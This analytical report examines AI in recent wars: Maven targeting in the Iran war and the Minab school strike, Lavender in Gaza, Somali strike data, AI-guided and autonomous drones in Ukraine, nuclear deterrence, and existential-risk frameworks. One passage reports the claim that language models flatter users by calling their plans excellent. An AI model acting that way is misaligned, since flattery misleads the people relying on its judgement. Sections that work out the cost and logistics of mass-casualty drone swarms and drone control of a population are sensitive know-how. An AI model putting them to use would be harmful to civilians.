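American commanders praised the software. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. A general said it had cut the time to send a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which protected American crews.

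Cooper said the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the war had achieved none of the president's stated goals. Both could be right, because Cooper's standard was much narrower.

According to O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House by July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Khamenei's son had succeeded his father. On 26 November, almost nine months after the first strikes, there was still no settlement, and Iran was attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that still used the Strait of Hormuz.

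The empty target list is consistent with the continuing attacks. Bases and factories don't move, so faster targeting exhausts the list sooner. The weapons Iran still fires must be ones that American forces failed to find or that Iran has built since. The regime also survived after foreign powers killed its leader, weeks after it had put down a nationwide uprising.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that the strike had killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. In November O'Connor put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, without naming a source. Death tolls often change as families identify bodies,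 but by either count the strike was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. A record from before the wall was built would have shown the school as part of the base. American officials have told reporters that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* cites Bloomberg's report that Central Command, which ran the war, had relied too heavily on Maven. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late November.

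If the officials are right, better object recognition alone would not have saved the school. A program can locate a building correctly and still list it as a military target because the record is ten years old. People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, and the CIA blamed outdated maps.

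Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can make this kind of error faster if it only copies what staff already do. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Armed forces could start checking without better AI. They could also ask for software that warns them about schools, but Lewis says they rarely do.

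Current models might not supply that warning. Albeu describes a test by the research firm Vals AI, which gave models satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or rank military targets. One picture showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of the standard tests, and in 72% when told it was a game. Results varied a lot between different companies' models. The test did not use Maven, and the models had only pictures, whereas a targeting team has other intelligence. But it shows that fresh pictures are not enough if the model can't tell a school from a barracks.

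A system that makes fewer mistakes per target can still cause more mistakes in total. Suppose staff working without software choose 2,000 targets a month and get 2% of them wrong, which is 40 mistakes. If software lets them choose 13,000 a month and get 1% wrong, that is 130 mistakes.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used several targeting systems in Gaza. One of them, Lavender, identifies people rather than buildings. Airwars reports that at one stage it had listed 37,000 potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

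At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, the list would take about 20 officers a year. The Israeli magazine +972, which revealed Lavender in 2024, reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and a 20-second check would catch few of them.

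The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants and that analysts must examine every target independently. The evidence against this comes from a few anonymous officers, whose habits may not be typical. Still, the officer who described himself as a stamp was admitting to poor work, which makes him easier to believe. His account also comes from a real war, unlike the automation-bias experiments. This evidence doesn't show how many of the 37,000 people Israel attacked.

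Lavender sorts a population by suspected membership of Hamas. With different training data, a similar classifier could help a secret police force identify organisers or suspected members of an opposition party.

### Somalia before and after Maven

To find out whether AI changes how many civilians die, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi's study for Airwars comes closest. It compares the two years before Maven arrived at an American special forces base in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, except for the last row, which is calculated from them.

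| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 come from more deaths per strike. This increase is less certain, because the numbers of harmful strikes, roughly 9 out of 64 and 32 out of 153, are too small to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard.

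Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but political decisions also contributed. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Trump's administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The study has no comparison country where the rules changed but Maven was absent, so it can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rule changes.

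The count of strikes is also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warned that Airwars' total for 2023 probably included strikes by other countries' forces, because Airwars counts incidents even when sources don't directly blame the United States. The earlier figures may have a similar problem. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions since 2007 killed between 91 and 167 civilians. The study's two minimum counts total 104 for only four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole period since 2007, so the study seems to have counted a broader set of alleged strikes.

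The official figures are harder to believe. According to The Intercept (2020), U.S. Africa Command said that hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child. Even if half the deaths in Airwars' count for those four years were recorded in error or caused by someone else, 52 would remain.

Shabibi concludes only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, the benefit that supporters of AI targeting had promised. A Palantir spokesperson said the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data don't support that claim, but a study this rough could easily miss a small benefit.

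### Why nobody can measure AI's share

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in an American air strike in Iraq in February 2024. The strikes that night hit more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said the same month that Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian by mistake, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the chief technology officer had meant.

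Both answers could be honest if nobody records which programs helped select a target. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. By 2025 Whitworth's agency had a standard label for intelligence reports that AI had produced, and an army could keep a record of the programs it used by attaching a similar label to every target file.

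Open files would not settle what role AI played in a strike, because it can contribute at several points. A program might find a vehicle, a language model might move it up the target list, and an officer who already suspected the driver might approve the strike. Researchers would have to know what the officer would have done without the software, and they rarely can. A 2019 strike in Syria comes close to providing an answer. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed. The ground commander, or somebody advising him, treated it as a threat, and the commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a survivor named Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

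The military rejected Barakat's claim, and Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. If information about a famous raid took seven years to come out, the public record of the Iran war is probably missing a lot. Secrecy can also hide successes, such as strikes an officer cancelled because the software had spotted a civilian.

### A Chinese cargo ship

In September 2026 CNN reported an error involving two nuclear powers. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces had already moved to force an inspection of the ship when officials discovered the mistake. One source said the error almost started a war.

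The source is anonymous and may have exaggerated. Boarding a cargo ship would have been a serious provocation, but China and the United States would have had many chances to stop before they fought each other, let alone used nuclear weapons. It is unclear what kind of software made the mistake. People discovered the mistake in time, as Petrov did in 1983, but only after they had begun to act on it.

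The case matters because it involves no autonomous weapon and no software in control of anything. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser on the US National Security Council, warns that machines now shape decisions before those decisions reach a human. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not apply to a false report about a ship.

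Joseph Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics, points out that armed forces buy these systems to decide faster, but checking the output slows them down. More training may not resolve this conflict. A government can more easily accept the risk of a quick decision about a radar site in Iran than about a Chinese ship, where a day's delay would do little harm and a mistake could have enormous consequences.

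### What nuclear states might learn

Governments rarely publish what they conclude from other countries' wars, so we can only infer the effect on deterrence. Leaders of nuclear states now know that the United States and Israel used conventional weapons to kill a head of state on the first day of a war. They may not care how much of that was due to AI. In 2003 the United States also began a war by trying to kill a ruler, Saddam Hussein, but he was not at the farm it bombed. Better targeting software may not explain the different outcomes, but a nervous ruler could reasonably assume that it helped.

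A leader who fears dying in the first hour of a war can share the authority to launch. Suppose only he can order retaliation, and a surprise attack has a 50% chance of killing him. The chance that anybody can retaliate is then 50%, even if every missile survives. If he gives the same authority to three commanders in different places, each with the same chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of the four survives is 94%. But four people could now launch by mistake or without good reason. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the total yearly risk rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

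North Korea adopted a similar policy before this war. Its 2022 law orders an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Khamenei's death gives other small nuclear powers a reason to copy that law. Existing software could have that effect.

The war might also make nuclear states worry that their nuclear weapons are vulnerable to attack. A thousand targets in a day is more than the total number of radars, command centres and missile bases in many countries. Faster targeting leaves a nuclear state less time to find out whether conventional attacks on such sites are the start of an attempt to disarm it.

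On the other hand, Iran could still fire back after nine months. The United States and Israel had the best targeting software in the world and far more time than a nuclear attacker would get, because a nuclear state could retaliate within minutes. That should reassure any country with mobile launchers. The comparison is imperfect because Iran needed only some of its many missiles and drones to survive, while a small nuclear power may have a few dozen large launchers that are easier to spot. But the attacker would have to destroy every one of them, and the United States and Israel fell far short of that in Iran.

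### Speed and victory

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible, but they don't assess whether hitting those targets will win the war. He also thinks officers have too little time to check that each target is legitimate.

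The failure in Iran is weak evidence against the targeting software, because the same campaign might have hit fewer targets without it and still failed. Heavy bombing did not win the wars in Korea or Vietnam either. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI.

Marcus (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*) blames AI for part of the bad strategy in the Iran war. He thinks language models understand the world too poorly to plan a war and tend to tell users that their ideas are excellent. This would be worrying if leaders had asked a model whether to attack, but Marcus only presumes that they used AI for strategy, and leaders have often overestimated their chances without it.

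The outcome might make governments more careful about starting wars with nuclear states, because even a country without nuclear weapons held out. But it could also encourage the belief that a faster attack would have worked. In January 2026, a month before the war, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. No public evidence shows whether such confidence influenced the decision to attack Iran, but if it did, the danger came from leaders' beliefs about software they already had.

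## War records: drones and autonomous weapons

In the war on Iran, software proposed targets and officers approved them. In Ukraine, software also flies the weapon part of the way, and in a few attacks it has picked the target. The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about drones than any other war since Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. But most of the figures come from the two armies or from companies that sell to them, and all of them have reasons to exaggerate.

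### What the software does

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. Its weak point is the radio link, which Russia and Ukraine both jam so heavily that many drones fail before they arrive. Russia responded first with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Ukraine put more effort into onboard software.

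NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of such software in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car on his screen, and let go of the controls once the software had locked on. The drone then followed the car by itself. The software, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can take over for the last 500 metres. It runs on a small computer inside the drone and learned to recognise vehicles from hours of combat footage.

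Software can also guide drones when jamming blocks satellite navigation. A former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the front told Business Insider that some drones compare their camera images with stored satellite maps, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

| Function | What software does in this war | What people still do |
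|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Matches camera pictures to stored maps | Choose the destination and load the maps |
| Final approach | Steers to a locked target, even if the link fails. Both sides use this routinely | Find the target and lock on to it |
| Target recognition | Spots the kinds of object it learned from, with many errors | Usually choose the target, though not always |
| Swarming | Very little so far outside trials and demonstrations | Fly or launch each drone |

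In a swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another without a pilot for each. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the claim. Drones in a swarm usually have to exchange radio messages, which an enemy can detect or jam.

The software is also less reliable than its makers suggest. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested it on moving vehicles (*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*). Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts.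 That result fits a hit rate of about 75%, but with so few companies it is also consistent with 60%. A drone that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from early 2025, found that AI typically did only part of the work of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, once advised Ukraine's government. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that in late 2026 she still thought drone autonomy fell short of its promise. By then she had also seen an exception.

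### A drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises what the New York Times learned from Ukrainian officers and the investigators who examined the wreckage. The operators had picked the petrol station but no particular object there, and one drone's software most likely picked the propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its way in and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

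The officers and investigators are on one side of the war, but the physical evidence is good. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs from $249. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its maps and the list of objects that the program had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the computer was a Jetson Orin.

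This was an autonomous weapon as defined here, since nobody chose the tanks as the target, but the choice of target did not cause the deaths. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear the building, as a piloted drone might if it lost its link. People had also decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

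Ukraine has used such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He said Ukraine had also recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Officials in Kyiv say a human decides to use AI in an attack, but that can be true even if the human decides only where to send the drone.

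A plateau in AI progress would not remove these weapons, because they need only a cheap computer and a program that recognises a few kinds of object, but it could leave them inaccurate for longer. Rob Lee, an American analyst, says Russia already uses AI on drones that attack Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv and wants to add it to more weapons in 2027, but that automatic recognition still makes many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). Zaporizhzhia now props plastic sheets at odd angles around its propane tanks to try to cause more of these errors.

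A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce. A drone that follows a target its pilot chose can look the same as one that chooses its own, with only the software differing. Investigators could read the software in Zaporizhzhia because Russia had not encrypted it, and Russia can easily start encrypting it.

### How many drones, and how often they hit

In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a similar figure of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Neither figure is an audited count or shows how many drones reached the front.

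Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it measures the ministry's purchases rather than production.

Drones also cause most of the losses. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times in March 2025 that they caused about 70% of deaths and injuries on both sides. *Engines of war* reports that, around the same time, the British research institute RUSI attributed 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to short-range drones. These figures may slightly overstate drones' share, because drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery shells.

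The evidence on hit rates is weaker. *Engines of war* quotes CSIS as saying that automatic guidance can raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025), also citing CSIS, reports that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit their targets. The Fourth Law claims that its own product, which costs from $150 and fits on other companies' drones, raises the hit rate two to five times. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI can make an army 10,000 times more effective, but nothing his company has published about hit rates supports a figure close to that.

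Even the company's lowest estimate would justify the price. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits 20% of the time, so each hit costs $5,000. A $150 module that doubled the hit rate would cut the cost per hit to about $2,900.

Nobody has published how many drones carry such modules now. In 2024 about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had them, and Bondar estimated that the army wanted them on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The defence ministry says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it gives no starting number. If guidance raised a drone's hit rate from 15% to 60% and half of all drones had it, the average hit rate would be 37.5%, two and a half times the rate without guidance, even if the AI itself didn't improve.

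### How many people ten million drones need

Drones save soldiers' lives partly by moving the work elsewhere. Someone has to build the drone, bring it to the front, charge its batteries, fit the explosive, find a target and fly. There is no official count of these people. The rough estimate in the table assumes that Ukraine flies all 10 million drones in a year and that each takes five hours to build, including parts. It also assumes that a crew of three flies ten drones a day, that two thirds of the crews are resting or training at any time, and that there is one three-person scouting crew for every two attack crews.

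| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Building drones and parts | 28,000 |
| Flying attack drones | 25,000 |
| Scouting for targets | 12,000 |
| Repair and supply, at one person for every two in the crews | 18,500 |
| Total | 83,500 |

The assumptions are guesses, and the true number could easily be half or double this estimate. Even double the 55,500 people outside the factories would be a small part of Ukraine's armed forces, which Zelensky put at 880,000 in January 2025. If a small minority of the army causes most of the enemy's losses, drones have concentrated killing power among far fewer people.

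Automatic guidance would let even fewer people do the same work. If the hit rate rose from 15% to 75%, the army would need only 2 million drones to hit as many targets. It would need four fifths fewer builders and attack crews, but scouts would still have to find every target. The total would fall to about 31,000 people, and scouts would become the largest group among the crews. Replacing them would take software that recognises targets reliably, and target recognition is the weakest part of present systems.

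The rest of the army is still needed, however. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of soldiers to a few because drones detect and attack larger ones. Russia still sends these small groups because soldiers must occupy a trench before an army can claim it.

A ruler who wanted drones to control his capital would face the same limit. Keeping 300 armed drones in the air day and night, with three people per drone on each of four shifts and half as many again for support, would take 5,400 people. If one operator could supervise ten drones, the total would fall to about 1,900, most of them changing batteries and making repairs. That is far fewer than a force of 50,000 riot police, so it would reduce the loyalty problem, but the 120 operators could still refuse orders or turn the drones on him. The drones could kill people in a crowd but could not arrest anybody.

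### Armed drones against a state's own people

Several governments have used armed drones at home, the most important case being Ethiopia. In November 2021, as rebels from the Tigray region advanced on the capital, Addis Ababa, the government declared a state of emergency. Within weeks it had driven them back, and many analysts credited much of this to armed drones bought abroad. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Tigray, killed more than 50 civilians.

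The drones may well have saved the government, which is the best evidence that drones can help keep a ruler in power. It also helped that the government called up large numbers of new soldiers and that the rebels had stretched their supply lines over hundreds of kilometres. Human pilots flew the drones, which were useful because the rebels were moving in columns of vehicles along open roads. Protesters in a city are easier to hit but much harder to tell apart from other people.

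Haiti's government began using explosive drones against gangs in the capital in March 2025. The gangs still held most of the city at the end of that year because the police did not have enough officers to take over the districts the drones had attacked. In September 2025, a drone strike aimed at a gang leader killed at least eight children. Nigeria's army killed at least 85 villagers at a religious festival in December 2023 after mistaking them for bandits.

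None of these was an attack on a protest, and the reports describe people choosing the targets. These cases show that soldiers and police will use drones against their fellow citizens, but not whether an operator finds it easier to kill a demonstrator on a screen than a policeman does in the street. That difference matters a lot for the loyalty problem.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Its security service had hidden 117 drones in lorries, which drivers parked near the bases, apparently without knowing what they carried. Zelensky said each drone had its own operator and the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

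Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that perhaps 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed, and analysts counted roughly a dozen wrecks in satellite pictures. Russia admitted only that some aircraft had caught fire. The loss was serious because Russia no longer makes Tu-95s, but the attack did not hit the land-based missiles and submarines that carry most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads.

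AI played a small part in the attack. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, software kept them on a planned route and set off their warheads when it detected a target. Pilots flew the other drones without AI. The attack was possible because of the smuggling and because the bombers stood in the open, where anyone could see them in satellite pictures.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites if the attack would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. President Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond, and on the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count. Russia had carried out similar bombardments before.

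The attack therefore supports the claim that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear power's forces, even when the attacker has no nuclear weapons. It is only weak evidence against the claim that such an attack quickly leads to nuclear war, because if one in ten such attacks led to nuclear use, the other nine would still end as this one did. Russia also knew that Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike. The same attack from the United States could have looked like the start of an attempt to disarm Russia.

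A newer kind of drone may matter more for nuclear forces because it could be used against mobile missile launchers. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, describes drones such as the American-made Hornet, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres, cost thousands of dollars and home in on targets partly by themselves. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Russia's missile launchers would probably be harder to find, because they patrol forests far from any border, while the supply vehicles use a limited number of roads behind a front that Ukraine watches constantly. Small countries such as North Korea have less room to hide launchers.

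### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan used large numbers of drones against each other for the first time in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and an air battle followed. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle until they find a target such as a radar and then dive into it. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck back, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

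Some of this fits the worry that drones destabilise deterrence. The Indian army thought many of Pakistan's drones were sent to test its air defences, and India said it had knocked out an air defence system at Lahore. An attack on radars can look like preparation for a larger attack, and the fighting did escalate two days later.

It is not clear that the drones caused the escalation. The crisis began with a massacre, and its most dangerous moments involved crewed aircraft and missiles. Each side lost many drones without treating the losses as a reason for a much larger war, which is consistent with the results of Lin-Greenberg's wargame. The drones may have given both governments a way to hit back while they looked for a way to end the fighting. It is just as possible that the drones encouraged each side to keep fighting for two more days, and one crisis is not enough evidence to tell which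 explanation is right.

No public evidence shows that newer AI made much difference to either side, and the Harop belongs to a family of weapons that Israel first built decades ago. If drones do make wars between nuclear rivals more likely, they can do so without better software.

### Could swarms become weapons of mass destruction?

Some researchers fear that drones could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. Each drone would carry a small charge, recognise a person and explode against them. Because the drones need no pilots, the number of deaths would depend mainly on how many the attacker could buy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that they could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them worked, an attacker would need 200,000 drones to kill 100,000 people. These would cost $20 million, or $40 million if delivery doubled the cost.

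Maas and colleagues replied in 2023 that this was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths within a few years across several regions. They gave two main reasons. States with nuclear weapons already have a cheaper way to kill on that scale, since an American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million. They also doubted that anybody could obtain enough drones, though they acknowledged that a motivated state might increase production.

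| | Figures that Maas and colleagues cited | Ukraine in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military attack drones | 2,000 bought worldwide over ten years (a 2019 forecast) | 10 million drones of all kinds a year, according to Zelensky |
| Civilian drones | 5 million sold worldwide in 2020, with 9.6 million forecast for 2030 | |

The argument that too few drones can be made for mass-casualty attacks no longer holds. Ukraine, whose economy is smaller than many others, says it makes more drones a year than the forecast for the whole world's civilian market in 2030. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, which Ukraine could build in about ten weeks. Maas and colleagues themselves wrote that such attacks could become feasible if the whole civilian drone industry switched to making weapons.

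Their argument about cost has become stronger, because Ukraine's drones cost hundreds of dollars or more, not $100. At $1,000 each, the drones in Aguirre's attack would cost $400 million, about 80 times the price of a B61 bomb, although the bomb's price leaves out the aircraft and the factories. The comparison doesn't apply to a state that cannot get nuclear weapons.

Getting the drones to their victims is probably the biggest obstacle now. Small drones fly perhaps 20 kilometres, so they would have to be launched nearby. If a lorry held 30 of them, 2 million would fill about 67,000 lorries, and Ukraine needed eighteen months to smuggle 117 drones into Russia. Aguirre's 50% figure is also generous, because people can go indoors.

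Civilians in the city of Kherson live within range of small drones, and Russian operators across the river have hunted them, dropping grenades on pedestrians, cars and ambulances. In May 2025, a UN commission found that these attacks, in Kherson and nearby areas, had killed almost 150 civilians in less than a year, and it called them crimes against humanity. Many residents have fled. The death toll is still thousands of times smaller than in the catastrophe that Maas and colleagues had in mind.

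Alexey Turchin, whom they also cite, thought that drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, armies adopted swarms as a strategic weapon, and more advanced AI was delayed. A plateau in AI would bring that delay, so on his account it would not remove the danger and might give it time to develop. Defences are improving, however, and both armies in Ukraine now use nets, jammers and interceptor drones.

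An unarmed minority inside a state's own borders would have none of these defences, and delivery would be much easier because the government already controls the roads. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression as dangers that need more research. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least 500,000 people within about a hundred days, and the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. If each death required ten drones, killing as many people would take 5 million drones. At the rates in the labour count, a government flying them over a year would still have to find about 28,000 people willing to take part, not counting factory workers, which is roughly a seventh of the number in Rwanda.

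## Expert judgement: which risks remain if AI stops improving

Studies of protests, simulated crises and battlefield records each cover one or two steps towards a catastrophe. To judge how likely a catastrophe is, researchers have to combine those steps with others that nobody has observed. Some have traced chains of cause and effect that start from ordinary AI, and others have asked groups of experts for estimates.

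### Ordinary AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. They define an existential catastrophe as any outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including extinction or a repressive regime that people can never remove. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, a situation that makes such an outcome more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might end without an existential catastrophe but gives governments a reason to build and use more dangerous weapons.

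Their diagram starts from AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building. Arrows lead from there to cybersecurity, social media, and relations between states, between a state and its citizens, and between states and companies. More arrows lead on to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental catastrophe, lasting repressive regimes and misaligned general intelligence. The table covers the links that matter for entrenchment and nuclear war.

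| Link | Support that the paper offers | Data or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| States use more AI surveillance | A 2019 study by Steven Feldstein found it in every major region, in autocracies and democracies | Data |
| Surveillance makes a repressive regime permanent | Laws lag behind the technology | Judgement |
| AI makes states more hostile to each other | Official warnings, such as an American commission's claim that the country's technological lead is under threat | Data on what officials fear, judgement on what they will do |
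| AI helps hackers more than defenders, which adds to the hostility | Researchers' arguments on both sides | Disputed judgement |
| Hostility leads to a nuclear first strike | An arms race might turn military | Judgement |
| Nuclear war threatens human survival | Climate models of a nuclear winter | Models, plus judgement about who would survive |

Most of the evidence supports the early steps from existing AI to a permanent authoritarian regime. Later research has added some evidence for the middle steps, such as the finding by Beraja and his co-authors that facial recognition reduces unrest in Chinese prefectures. This evidence does not show that AI can make a regime permanent.

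Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare the dangers roughly by counting the arrows in their diagram. They think AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most attention, because hostility between states bears on five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance bears only on repressive regimes. But this count doesn't reflect how strong each link is. For example, one arrow runs from the energy used to train AI models to environmental catastrophe. That link rests on data but hardly matters, since the paper's figure for training one language model, 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such comparisons between dangers "speculative at best". They also chose not to weigh AI's benefits, so the diagram can show how AI might add to a danger but not whether the danger grows overall.

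If AI stopped improving now, all the links in the table would remain, because today's AI is well beyond what developers had a clear path to building in 2022.

### Damage that builds up

Most arguments about existential risk from AI concern one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken a society over years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

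Her illustration is an invented world in 2040. Forged videos have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

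Parts of this argument rest on data. Engineers have studied how the failure of one power station can spread through a grid, and Kasirzadeh cites spyware attacks on opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland. The argument also relies on the judgement that such harms would reinforce each other faster than people could repair them, and that the final collapse would be permanent.

Damage from AI accumulates only when it outpaces repair. Suppose a society loses 5 points of resilience a year to AI and regains 3 through reforms and repairs, and a serious shock would ruin it once its net loss reached 60 points. It would reach that point in 30 years. If a plateau in AI capabilities cut the yearly loss to 2 points, it would never get there. But if the damage comes from people using existing tools more widely, a plateau might leave the yearly loss at 5.

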